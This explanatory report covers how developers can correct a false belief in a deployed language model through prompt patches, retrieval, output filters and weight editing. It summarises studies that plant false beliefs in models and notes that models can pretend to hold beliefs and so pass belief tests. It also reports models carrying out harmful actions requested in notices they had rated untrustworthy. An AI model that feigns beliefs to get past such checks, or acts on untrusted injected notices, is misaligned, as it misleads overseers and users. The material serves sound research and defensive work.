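To illustrate this, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. By the definition used here, that is a random error and not a systematic belief. Guessing explains why a model answers when it should not, but a systematic error also needs a reason for the model to make the same guess each time. For the false dose, the reason might be that similar medicines have a limit of 40 milligrams. In that case the developer could search the training data for the false dose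 and find nothing, and teaching the model to express uncertainty might help more than replacing one fact. This is most likely to happen with rare subjects, since models fabricate more about concepts that seldom appear in their training text, which *PhantomBench* (2026) describes as well established.

### Measuring how deep a belief goes

Two models may both answer "40 milligrams" every time and still differ in how firmly they hold the belief. One might drop it at the first challenge, while the other defends it and draws further conclusions from it. In the most detailed study of this difference, published in October 2025, Slocum and colleagues measured the three parts of belief depth separately: whether the model uses the belief in related tasks, whether it keeps the belief when challenged, and how it represents the belief internally.

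Researchers planted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, normally one at a time, and sorted the claims by how plausible the model would find them. A separate probe test, described below, used a smaller model.

| Class | Claims | Example | Result with SDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant falsehood | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law. | Often failed under scrutiny |
| Subtle falsehood | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. | Mostly survived scrutiny, but a strict probe detected it |
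| False event before the model's cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022. | Mostly survived scrutiny; 3 of 5 escaped the strict probe |
| False event after the cutoff | 5 | Trump abandoned his April 2025 tariff plan within days. | Mostly survived scrutiny; all 5 escaped the strict probe |

The researchers compared three methods: prompting, knowledge editing, and synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF). For prompting, another model wrote 20 persuasive system prompts for each claim, and the researchers kept the most effective. For knowledge editing, they used a technique called AlphaEdit.

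The tests of related tasks included practical jobs, questions about a claim's consequences, and rough estimates that depend on the claim indirectly, through several steps. One false claim was that traders unconsciously choose prices that follow the Fibonacci sequence, an effect supposedly discovered in 2018. When a user asked for help with a failing trading program, the prompted and SDF models both built this effect into their solutions. Prompting and SDF generally did well on these tests, though blatant falsehoods carried over less to practical jobs. Editing did poorly, often changing one aspect of a claim but not the rest. However, the editing method, AlphaEdit, was designed for single associations, and these claims came as detailed stories.

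The methods differed more when the researchers challenged the models' beliefs. They told the models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. Asked about the Kansas vote, the SDF model still answered that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%, while the prompted and edited models correctly answered that voters had defeated it. SDF models also mostly kept their false beliefs when asked to find the error in a text, and when another model pointed out contradictions in a four-turn debate, whereas prompted models often abandoned theirs.

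In a test with Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons before it answers, up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning did not consistently weaken six planted beliefs, and the model changed its position partway through in at most 10% of cases. Among models with 1 billion to 72 billion weights, belief was as strong or stronger in the larger ones. A developer therefore can't rely on longer reasoning or a larger model to correct a false belief.

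Contradictory evidence had more effect than argument. When a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth, belief in the planted claims fell substantially. But a search that returned the false account similarly reduced an unmodified model's belief in the truth. Authoritative documents changed the models' beliefs whether or not the documents were right.

For the third measure, the researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell true statements from false ones using the model's internal activity. An ordinary probe classified most claims planted by prompting or SDF as true and the original facts as false. They then trained a stricter probe on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, in which they had planted 20 false and 20 true claims. It detected most of the false ones, apart from the SDF events in the table. This doesn't prove that the model disbelieved those claims,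 because the synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, and the probe may have picked up on traces of that style.

Another way of reading a model's internal activity distinguishes more clearly between a false fact the model was given in a prompt and one it believes. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, counted how often words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in the middle layers of the model Qwen3-8B. These words appeared far more often when the prompt contained a false fact than when it contained none. When the model went along with the false fact, it almost always mentioned that the fact came from the prompt. After SDF on a false fact, the model's internal activity no longer marked that fact as false.

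### Belief or pretence

A model can pass many belief tests by pretending to hold the belief. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an experiment that used a system prompt to make Llama 3.3 70B pretend that honey spoils quickly. The model scored 100% on four common belief tests, better than a version fine-tuned on 10,000 documents. It still scored nearly 100% after a warning that it had been trained on something false.

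Slocum and colleagues got a different result with a similar instruction. Their pretending model did well on direct questions but poorly when told to scrutinise its own reasoning. The two experiments used different claims, so it is unclear how far their results conflict. In Slocum and colleagues' tests where the false answer would cause real harm, the pretending model gave it much less often than the SDF model did, at least for subtle falsehoods and events before the cutoff. The LessWrong post describes a similar test with the claim that bleach is a good sports drink, in which no method got above 20%. A commenter suspected that the fine-tuning documents for that claim were faulty.

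This objection matters less for diagnosing a released model, because nobody has told it to pretend, and the post accepts that the tests work in that situation. It matters more after a system-prompt patch, because a model that answers 20 milligrams may only be following its prompt and could go back to 40 when a user argues.

### Planting a falsehood and correcting one

Slocum and colleagues planted falsehoods in a model that had learned the truth, or at least nothing that contradicted it. This limits what their results show about a recall, which has to replace a falsehood the model has already learned with the truth. Much of the later evidence on editing and further training has the same limit.

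Correction should be easier when the truth fits with the rest of what the model has learned. SDF worked least well on claims that contradicted basic knowledge, which a true correction will seldom do. The model may also have seen the truth in training and given it too little weight. Slocum and colleagues found that, on most measures, the probability an unmodified model gave to a false claim in multiple-choice questions explained about 60% of the variation in how well SDF planted that claim. Before choosing a remedy, a developer could measure the probability the model gives to the correct dose, though nobody appears to have tested whether the relationship also holds for corrections.

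Experiments that plant false beliefs may also exaggerate the side effects of changing what a model believes. *What happens when you train models on false facts* reports that such training made true and false statements harder to tell apart inside the model, but training on true facts may not have that effect.

A false belief should be harder to correct when it comes from many varied texts, because variety made SDF beliefs spread to related tasks. It should also be harder to correct when the truth seems unlikely to the model, as Maduro's capture evidently did to ChatGPT and Perplexity.

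Chauhan and colleagues tested correction on Qwen3-4B-Base. Besides the rounding error, they studied two misreadings they had planted by fine-tuning. One version of the model read "at most 7" as "below 7" in 92% of samples and counted "the k-th smallest" item from zero in nearly all of them. The model then wrote its own exercises, tried each one eight times, and trained on the attempts that matched an answer key. When the key came from a copy of the model without the misreadings, correct answers about "at most" rose from 3–5% to between 23% and 58% after three rounds, across four runs. The other misreading hardly changed in one run of six rounds, but in another run training corrected it after a slow start.

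The difference arises because training kept only exercises that the model solved in one to seven of eight attempts. If the model gives the true answer with probability p, an exercise qualifies with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁸ − p⁸. This probability is about 22% when p is 3% and 8% when p is 1%, so a model that almost never gives the true answer has almost nothing to learn from. Training on documents that state the truth avoids this problem because the model does not have to find the answer itself.

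The corrections also introduced new errors. After learning that "at most 7" includes 7, the model began to miscount lists that did not contain a 7. Given 3, 5 and 8, it might count three numbers instead of two, apparently including the nearest value above the limit. By the third round, it overcounted in 18% to 38% of samples on such lists, which it had counted correctly under the old misreading. In the invented case, a model might learn the 20-milligram limit and start halving the limits of related medicines, an error that repeated questions about the original medicine would not reveal.

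## Can instructions, retrieved sources or output filters correct it?

A developer can add a line to a system prompt, replace a retrieved document or block an answer much faster than it can retrain the model. Each change may take less than a day, and the developer can undo it just as quickly. But the false belief stays in the weights, so the model can still repeat it wherever these changes are missing.

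### When the prompt and the weights disagree

If the developer of the invented model adds "the maximum daily dose is 20 milligrams" to its system prompt, the weights still favour 40. The prompt is part of the text that the model continues, so the new line makes "20" more likely, but the increase may not be enough to outweigh what the model learned in training. Researchers call this a conflict between context and memory.

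Recent commercial models usually accept what the context says, even when it contradicts what they learned in training. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, asked five models 450 questions, mostly about films and other creative works, and put a sentence asserting a wrong answer before each one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted the wrong answer 99% of the time and GPT-5.5 98%. The rates fell to 85% and 84% when the models answered first and then read the contradicting sentence in a second message. Models kept their answers more often on well-known subjects. Claude switched 95% of the time on the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia views and 72% of the time on those with the most.

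A system-prompt patch has the advantage of coming before the model's first answer. It may work less well in a conversation that began before the patch, because the text still includes the model's earlier answer of 40.

Telling the models which source to trust had the largest effect. When told to use only the supplied document, all five models gave its answer every time. When told to rely on their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, Claude followed the document 8% of the time and GPT-5.5 6%, while the open-weight models Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3 followed it 51% and 71% of the time. A patch should therefore tell the model to use the corrected figure even if it learned a different one in training. A user who asks for an answer "from your own knowledge" might unintentionally undo the patch.

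In these tests the contradicting sentence was false and came in the user's message, with no system prompt, so the percentages may not apply to a true correction from the developer. The models' original answers were often wrong too. Claude, for example, got only 52% of the questions right without help. In one version of the test, Llama gave up its wrong answers 83% of the time and its right ones 57% of the time, while the other four models showed no significant difference. Llama's result is mildly encouraging for correcting a deployed model, but many of those wrong answers were probably guesses, which should be easier to change than a stable false belief.

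The wording of the correction also matters. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, told small models that grass is purple and then asked for its colour. Qwen2.5 7B followed the claim 90% of the time when told the grass was "definitely" purple, and 14% of the time when told this was an unverified rumour. Naming a credible source, citing evidence or describing a consensus also made models more likely to follow a claim. Changing "I might be wrong" to "I am certain" made almost no difference.

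To find out why, they compared each model's internal activity on matching prompts with high and low authority, and found a direction along which the activity differed. They then swapped the values along that direction between the two prompts, leaving the rest alone. The swap reproduced 68% of the effect of authority in Qwen, 56% in Llama and 30% in OLMo, whereas swaps along random directions did almost nothing. So these models represent how authoritative a claim sounds, and this partly determines whether they follow it.

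Other details of the prompt can matter even more. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested 31 models with prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about Poland's capital. Rephrasing the question changed a model's rate of relying on memory by as much as 95 percentage points. Replacing the false sentence with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens made every model more likely to follow the context. Inserting a paragraph about plant cells between the claim and the question made some models follow the claim more often and others much less often.

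Larger models relied more on memory in this study, which seems to contradict the near-total compliance of Claude and GPT-5.5. But none of the 31 models had more than 32 billion parameters, and many had received no post-training. Post-training increased reliance on memory in one family and reduced it in another, so a developer can't assume a patch that works on one model will work on another. The safest patch is probably a short passage that gives the correct limit, names the regulator or label it comes from and says that it replaces earlier figures. The developer would still have to test it in its final position in the prompt, with many versions of the question.

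### Customers who write their own prompts

API customers send their own system prompts, so a correction added to the system prompt in the developer's apps does not reach a nurse who uses a hospital's software. The developer can publish the correction and ask customers to add it, but each customer then has to find out about the problem, change its software and check that the correction works with its own instructions. People who run an open-weight model on their own computers would have to do the same.

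### The cost of many patches

Adding one instruction is easy, but a developer that corrects every false belief this way ends up with a long list. Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, gave three models between one and twenty instructions at a time, such as a word limit or a required heading, and checked automatically whether the models followed each one. With a single instruction, all three complied about 96% of the time. With twenty, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed 60% of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash 43% and GPT-5-mini 20%. The models gave no sign that they had dropped an instruction, so a developer could not tell from the answer that a correction had stopped working.

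Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, tested prompts with up to 160 rules. By 80 rules, none of five models produced a response that obeyed them all. This measure is strict, since one missed rule fails the whole response. The rules in both experiments also applied to every answer, and Anand and Chattaraj combined theirs at random, so some could not be satisfied together. A correction about one medicine matters only when someone asks about that medicine, so it should interfere less with other corrections. Nobody appears to have measured how many factual corrections a model can follow in one prompt.

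The position of a patch may matter too. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) reports that GPT-4o mini followed the last rules in a list worst, although some other models give later instructions more weight. A developer that always adds new patches at the end could be putting them where the model is least likely to follow them.

Such lists tend to grow because removing a line feels riskier than keeping it. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (2026), a study of the instruction files that programmers write for coding agents, calls this "catastrophic remembering". Programmers keep adding instructions after occasional failures until the file holds as many as the model can follow. A developer can avoid this by recording the reason for each patch and retesting without it when a new model comes out. Anthropic evidently did something similar when it dropped its sentence about Trump for Opus 4.7.

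The patch also costs money to run, because the model reads it in every conversation, even when the topic is unrelated. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) list a price of $8 per million input tokens for Claude Fable 5.2. At that price, a 100-token patch costs $80,000 for every 100 million times the model reads it. The developer's own costs are presumably lower, but a hundred such patches would still be expensive.

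### Training a model to believe its prompt

Slocum and colleagues found that prompted beliefs are shallow, since models abandoned them when challenged. In November 2026, Sutradhar and Roger tried to make such beliefs deeper by training a model to treat text in a marked part of its prompt as its own knowledge. They wanted to give models false beliefs during safety tests without repeating SDF for each one.

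Because the original Qwen3-8B almost always attributed a false fact to its prompt, the researchers trained it on synthetic documents about many false facts. Each document followed a tag containing the fact it assumed to be true, so the model learned to write as though the tag were correct. The researchers then put new facts in the tag and measured the belief rate, the share of responses that use the fact without mentioning the tag or the prompt.

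On simple questions, the belief rate rose from 0.09 in the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. On questions about a fact's consequences, and on estimates that depended on it indirectly, the trained model did nearly as well as models given SDF on that fact. It did less well on practical tasks and on events after the model's cutoff, where it more often attributed the fact to its prompt. That is a drawback for a recall, because developers often use system prompts to correct outdated beliefs.

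The researchers also challenged the belief by asking the model whether the fact was accurate, telling it that reliable sources disagreed, and then telling it to correct itself. The original model asserted the false fact throughout in 0.6% of conversations, compared with 47% for the trained model. A further stage of training, which rewarded the model for using the fact without naming its source, raised the trained model's rate to 55%. Models with SDF on the individual fact still asserted it throughout more often.

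The 0.6% probably makes ordinary prompting look worse than it would be in a recall. A conversation counted only if the model endorsed the fact in its first answer, and the fact was false, so the original model had good reason to reject it straight away. It is also fine for a model to mention its prompt in a recall, since "according to the information I have been given, the limit is 20 milligrams" is a good answer. A developer should worry more about a model that goes back to 40 milligrams when the patient objects.

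Because a model can learn to sound convinced, Sutradhar and Roger also repeated their count of words such as "false" in the model's internal activity. They obtained these counts with the Jacobian lens. A language model processes text in layers, 36 in Qwen3-8B, and only the last layer's output becomes probabilities for the next word. The lens uses a fitted matrix for each layer to estimate what that layer's activity would contribute to the final output, then translates the result into words. The count at each position in the text covers the ten strongest words, in English or Chinese.

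This count averaged 0.534 just after the original model read a false fact in the tag, and 0.007 just after it read a true one. After training, the averages were 0.013 and 0.010, so the model no longer seemed to represent the false fact as false. Fitting a new lens to each trained model gave the same result, which suggests that the drop did not come from the lens misreading internal activity that training had changed. The model with the extra reward stage more often abandoned facts under pushback if they had produced more of these words. A developer with access to the weights might use this count to predict which patches will fail.

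The method has not yet worked as well on a larger model. After similar training, Qwen3.6-27B used the facts about 90% of the time, but at most 20% of its responses did so without citing the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger describe the technique as a research tool, not something for deployed models. If a developer deployed it, anyone who could write in the tag could give the model a false belief as easily as a true one. The experiment also did not test a true correction on a model that had learned a falsehood. A model that firmly believes in the 40-milligram limit might internally mark the correct limit as false.

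### Correcting one fact without disturbing others

A single added line can also change answers to questions it was not meant to affect. Researchers studying in-context knowledge editing, which tries to replace a stored fact using only the prompt, therefore judge a correction by three criteria. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines these as reliability, generality and specificity, and compares several methods, including a new one called MO-IKE. The table gives scores for the small model Llama 3.2 3B.

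| Criterion | What it requires | Example | Short added statement | MO-IKE, average of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The original question gets the corrected answer. | "What is the maximum daily dose?" gets 20. | 55.3% | 91.1% |
| Generality | Rephrased questions, and questions that depend on the fact, get answers that agree with the correction. | "How much can I take in a day?" gets 20. | 25.7% | 77.7% |
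| Specificity | Answers about other facts stay as they were. | A related medicine keeps its own limit. | 34.3% | 63.4% |

Of these methods, the short statement is the closest to a one-line patch. MO-IKE instead adds a set of worked examples to the prompt. Some repeat the corrected fact, some answer a rephrased question with it, and some state neighbouring facts that should not change. A small separate model selects and orders the examples. Its training reward rises when the correction works and falls when a rephrased question gets the old answer or a neighbouring fact changes.

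These aims conflict. *Dynamic Retriever for In-Context Knowledge Editing via Policy Optimization* (Nafee, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method that rewarded only successful corrections. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, it scored 87.1% for reliability but 41.0% for specificity, because it learned to leave out the examples that protected other facts. But including too many protective examples can push the model back to its old answer.

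Even with MO-IKE, the model preferred the new answer to the right one on more than a third of the neighbouring questions. In the invented case, that would mean giving the 20-milligram limit for a medicine with a different limit. The generality score covers only rephrased questions, so it does not show whether the correction would reach the dosing calculator.

Wang and colleagues used models with at most 8 billion weights. Today's commercial models would surely score higher for reliability, given that Claude and GPT-5.5 readily followed a single sentence. Their specificity is less certain, because Jeripity Venkata did not ask those two models about neighbouring facts. A developer that uses a prompt to correct a claim about one medicine should also test related medicines.

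### Correcting the documents

Retrieval offers two kinds of fix, depending on where the error came from. If the false dose came from a misprinted leaflet, replacing the leaflet corrects every answer that depends on that copy as soon as the search index updates. If it came from the model's weights, the developer can add a trusted document, such as the official label, and have the software fetch it whenever a question concerns the medicine. One document can cover questions in many phrasings and languages, and unlike a system-prompt patch, it takes up space in the prompt only when it is relevant.

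The old document has to be removed, because the model could still use it if a correct one were only added beside it. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, tested seven models on 5,781 cases in which the supplied texts contradicted each other. The models often failed to resolve the contradiction and tended to favour whichever evidence came first. Earlier studies that Jeripity Venkata reviews found that models tend to favour the passage that matches what they learned in training. A model with the false belief in its weights would therefore be more likely to use a leftover leaflet that says 40.

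Labelling the old leaflet as unreliable may not be enough. *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with false notices that asked for actions such as payments or calendar changes. The models rated how trustworthy each notice was before acting, yet they carried out the harmful action for 27% to 99% of the notices they had rated untrustworthy, depending on the model. A general warning about misinformation helped most of the models but could make them refuse legitimate requests. With Gemini 3.6 Flash, it cut harmful actions from 29% to 7% and legitimate ones from 89% to 48%.

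A model can also overlook a correct document among others. In Eliav's tests with made-up facts, models found the right answer almost every time in texts of up to roughly 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, but accuracy fell sharply in longer ones. Near their limits, the models mostly refused to answer rather than making something up, which is a safer failure in a medical setting. But because the facts were made up, the models had no stored answer to fall back on. The invented model has one, and might answer 40 if it overlooked the label.

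Retrieval does nothing when the search doesn't run, as happened when ChatGPT denied Maduro's capture and as happens when a user turns search off. If the model decides when to search, a systematic false belief makes the problem worse, because a model that is confident in the wrong dose is less likely to look it up. The developer can avoid this by having separate software start the search whenever a question names the medicine. That software could still miss a request for a dosing calculator if the programmer writes "this drug" and gives its name in an attached file. As with system prompts, API customers get the corrected documents only if they use the developer's retrieval service or build their own.

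### Blocking the answer

In late 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT would not write certain names, including Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber, Guido Scorza and, for a short time, David Mayer. According to an Ars Technica report in the AI Incident Database, a hard-coded filter checked the model's output before the user saw it and ended the chat with an error message. 404 Media found that typing one of the names anywhere in a conversation set off the filter. TechSpot reported that asking ChatGPT to print a name backwards did not get around it.

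At least two of these people had complained about ChatGPT's false statements about them. ChatGPT had claimed that Hood, an Australian mayor, went to prison for bribery, when he was the whistleblower in the case. He threatened to sue in 2023, and TechSpot reports that OpenAI eventually agreed to filter out the claim. Turley, a law professor, had written that ChatGPT defamed him. OpenAI did not explain the list, but Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* interprets the blocks as a way to avoid legal threats.

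The filter probably stopped ChatGPT from repeating the accusation against Hood, and it did not require retraining the model. It was also easy to change, since OpenAI unblocked "David Mayer" within about a day of the reports, according to ZME Science. But it covered only the consumer apps. Willison (2024) noted that the API was "entirely unaffected", so a business using the same model through the API had no such protection.

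Because OpenAI blocked the names rather than the false claims, the filter also suppressed true statements, such as that Hood had exposed the bribery. ZME Science pointed out that Brian Hood is a common name, and the filter applied to everyone who shared it. Particle News says this could cause trouble for teachers and developers whose work includes such names, for example in a class list. It also reports concerns that someone could deliberately put a blocked name into a text to disrupt ChatGPT.

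A narrower filter would look for the claim itself, which is harder. For the invented medicine, software could block any answer that contains both its name and "40 milligrams". This would block answers that state the false limit, but also correct warnings that 40 milligrams is an overdose. It would let through an answer that recommends two 20-milligram tablets a day, and code that accepts any number up to 40. A second model could check the meaning of each answer, but this would add cost and delay, and the model would need access to the correct limit.

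## Can the fact be edited inside the model?

Knowledge editing tries to replace the false dose in the model's weights. If that worked, the model would answer 20 milligrams in every product that runs the edited version, including those of API customers who write their own system prompts, without extra text in each conversation. Early tests suggested that almost every edit succeeded. More realistic tests have found much lower success rates, and most methods badly damage a model that receives many edits.

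### Finding where the model stores a fact

The best-known method is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). Meng, Bau and colleagues developed it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), after looking for where the model GPT-2 XL recalls facts, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle.

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called a vector, and updates it in a series of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. The researchers ran the model three times on the same prompt. In the first run, they recorded its normal internal activity. In the second, they added random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which tended to make the answer "Seattle" unlikely. In the third, they kept the noise but restored the original activity at one token in one layer.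 If "Seattle" became likely again, the activity at that spot had helped to produce the answer.

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the model's internal state at a single point in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Most of this came from the feed-forward parts, whose outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward parts in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes the end of the subject's name.

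### Writing in a new fact

ROME treats one matrix in such a layer as a table. A vector that represents the subject serves as the key, and multiplying the matrix by the key gives a value, a vector that represents facts about the subject. The edit changes the matrix so that the same key gives a new value:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

The superscript T turns a column of numbers into a row, and C⁻¹ is the inverse of C. The table defines the other symbols and gives their values in a two-dimensional example.

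| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| W | The matrix before the edit | [[1, 0], [0, 1]] |
| k | The key for the subject | (1, 0) |
| v | The new value that the key should give | (0, 1) |
| C | A summary of the keys that occur in ordinary text, estimated from Wikipedia | [[1, 0], [0, 1]] |
| Λ | The difference between the new value and the old one, scaled to fit the key | (−1, 1) |
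| W′ | The matrix after the edit | [[0, 0], [1, 1]] |

To correct the maximum dose of the invented medicine, engineers would run the model on its name several times, with different random words before it, and average the model's activity at the end of the name to get k. They would then search for a v that makes the model complete "The maximum daily dose is" with 20. The search also penalises changes in how the model completes "This medicine is a", so that the edit doesn't change how the model describes the medicine itself.

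In the example, the key (1, 0) originally gives the value (1, 0), which can stand for 40 milligrams. The new value (0, 1) stands for 20. The difference between them is (−1, 1) and the denominator is 1, so

W′ = [[1, 0], [0, 1]] + [[−1, 0], [1, 0]] = [[0, 0], [1, 1]].

The key (1, 0) now gives (0, 1), as intended. The key (0, 1) has no overlap with (1, 0), so it gives the same value as before. But if a related medicine has the key (0.6, 0.8), its value changes from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1.4), although nobody meant to edit it.

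By the formula, any other key q receives a fraction (C⁻¹k)ᵀq / (C⁻¹k)ᵀk of the intended change, which is 0.6 for the related medicine. The matrix C is meant to shrink that fraction for keys that are common in text. If the related medicine came up so often that C became [[4.24, 4.32], [4.32, 6.76]], its fraction would fall to about 0.09. However, the fraction for the key (0, 1) would go from zero to about −0.64, so protecting one fact would change another. Real keys have thousands of dimensions, which leaves much more room to avoid this trade-off. Still, a rarely mentioned medicine adds little to C and presumably gets little protection from it.

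Meng and colleagues tested ROME by planting 7,500 false facts in GPT-2 XL, one at a time. The new answer became more probable than the old one in almost every case, and in 96.4% of cases when they rephrased the prompt. On questions about related subjects, the right answer was more probable than the false one 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Fine-tuning a single layer on the new fact instead reduced that figure to 40.4%.

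Meng and colleagues also described limits that matter for a recall. ROME edits work in one direction, so "the Space Needle is in Seattle" and "Seattle's famous landmark is the Space Needle" need separate edits. They had not studied numerical knowledge, which the invented case involves. An edited model may also generate other false claims that fit the new fact. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model produced the claim that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. The researchers intended ROME mainly as a tool for studying how models store knowledge.

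### Editing many facts

A developer may have more than one falsehood to correct. MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, writes thousands of facts at once. It puts the keys for all the new facts into one matrix, K, and the differences between their new and current values into another, R. The change to the weights is then

Δ = RKᵀ(C₀ + KKᵀ)⁻¹,

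where C₀ is the Wikipedia summary multiplied by a number that sets how strongly to protect existing facts. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, six of them in the model GPT-J. After 10,000 edits with real-world facts, GPT-J answered 96.7% of the edited questions correctly and 89.7% of the rephrased ones. Its accuracy on unrelated facts was 26.6%, almost the same as before. That last result is less reassuring than it looks, because the test picked the unrelated facts at random, and the ROME researchers had warned that damage is most likely among closely related subjects.

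MEMIT trades off new facts against old ones. AlphaEdit, by Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), tries to avoid this by allowing only changes that preserve a sample of existing facts. It takes the keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia, finds the directions that those keys barely use, and confines the edit to them. If K₀ contains the sampled keys and P projects onto the unused directions, then ΔPK₀ = 0. So (W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀, and the sampled keys give the same values as before. A further term protects the facts added by earlier edits.

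The two-dimensional example shows why only so many keys can be protected. Protecting the related medicine's key, (0.6, 0.8), leaves only the direction (0.8, −0.6) for the edit. Protecting (0, 1) as well leaves no direction, so no edit is possible. Real models have far more directions, but few are completely unused, so AlphaEdit allows edits along those that the sampled keys use very little. The protection is therefore approximate, and it covers only facts whose keys resemble the sampled ones.

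Fang and colleagues planted 2,000 false facts in Llama 3 8B. AlphaEdit made the new answer more probable than the old one in 98.9% of cases, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT. AlphaEdit's edits lowered the score for leaving related facts unchanged from 89.5% to 67.9%, which was still the best of the methods they compared.

### Tests that leaked the answer

Most of these experiments planted falsehoods. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) instead tried to correct real mistakes, which is much closer to a recall. They collected 19,249 questions from three widely used question-answering sets, kept those that Llama 2 7B got wrong, and tried to correct each one separately with six editing methods. On average, the edited model then answered 38.5% of these questions correctly. When they scored the same edits using earlier studies' procedure, the average was 96.8%.

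The earlier procedure gave the model part of the answer. It used teacher forcing, in which the tester supplies the correct words so far at every step and asks the model only for the next one. In normal use, the model has to continue from its own words, including any mistakes. Yang and colleagues illustrate teacher forcing with a question about who wrote the song "If I Were a Boy". The right answer is BC Jean and Toby Gad. If an edited model began with "Beyoncé", the tester would replace that with "BC" and the model would continue from there, so it could score three words out of five for a wrong answer.

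The old procedure also stopped the model once its answer was as long as the correct one, which hid anything it would have added. One edited model correctly answered "April 1st" to a question about April Fools' Day, but then added that April 1st "ends at noon on April 2nd". With Llama 3 8B, ROME scored 95.4% when the testers cut the answers to the right length and 47.8% when the model's answers ran to their natural end. If the correct dose is 20 milligrams, a model that answers "20 milligrams, or 40 for adults" would pass the old test and still endanger the patient.

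The average of 38.5% includes two methods that did very badly, GRACE at 1.2% and WISE at 21.6%. When the questions kept their original wording, ROME corrected 58.5% of the real errors, MEMIT 55.2%, and a constrained form of fine-tuning 61.1%. ROME's score fell to 41.1% on rephrased questions, so even a good editing method failed on more than half of them.

HalluEditBench, an earlier collection of test questions, had already included only facts that models got wrong before editing, because any editing method looks good if the model could already answer correctly.

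### Negated and true-or-false questions

An edit can also make a model produce the right words without regard to their meaning. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, October 2025) tested nine methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, by making 2,000 edits to a model and then adding "not" to the prompts. One edit changed the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English. Given the prompt "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not", the edited model still continued with "English".

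On three of four datasets, edited versions of Llama 3 8B gave the new answer to 52% to 89% of such negated prompts. The rate was 4% to 8% on the fourth dataset, where the edits had also worked less well. An unedited model might also handle unfinished negative sentences badly, so these figures do not prove that editing caused the errors.

In a second experiment, the researchers reversed the edits, for example by editing in the statement that Darrieux's mother tongue is *not* English, and then asked the model what her mother tongue is. Across the four datasets, Llama gave the answer the edit had ruled out in 34% to 92% of cases. An engineer who edited in the statement "the maximum dose is not 40 milligrams" could therefore strengthen the false belief that it is.

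Liu and colleagues suspect that the edit mainly links the subject's name to the new answer and largely ignores the words between them. This fits how ROME works, since its key represents only the subject. If they are right, a model edited to give 20 milligrams as the maximum dose might also output 20 when someone asks about the starting dose or the number of tablets in a packet.

They also asked the edited models whether the new statements were true or false. After editing with MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B gave the new answer to 93.4% of the direct questions in one dataset but judged only 37.3% of the corresponding statements to be true. These edits replaced true facts with false ones, which may partly explain the low figure. On another dataset, the figures were 96.5% and 48.8%. A hospital that uses a model to check prescriptions relies on this kind of judgement, and a test that only asks for the dose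 would miss the failure.

### When the model sees both answers

In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked edited models to choose between the old answer and the new one. They call it "surface compliance" when a model writes the new answer to an open question but does not pick it from a list. They made 1,000 edits to Llama 3 8B with each of three methods.

| Model | Writes the new answer | Picks it from a list | Picks it after reading text that supports the old answer |
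|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 18.1% | 33.7% | 14.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 78.0% | 79.4% | 5.9% |
| RLEdit | 72.5% | 41.9% | 15.9% |
| UltraEdit | 58.5% | 37.3% | 14.5% |

Two newer methods, RLEdit and UltraEdit, clearly show surface compliance. Models edited with them wrote the new answer much more often than the unedited model did, but picked it from a list only slightly more often. AlphaEdit did well on both measures, so the problem does not affect every method equally.

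The last column is also worrying for AlphaEdit. After reading text that argued for the old answer, the model edited with AlphaEdit picked the new answer only 5.9% of the time, less often than an unedited model. The model had written that text itself before the edit, which may have made the text unusually persuasive. But an old leaflet that lists the previous dose could have a similar effect. Slocum and colleagues tested AlphaEdit on a larger model and also found that edited models often gave up their new beliefs when challenged.

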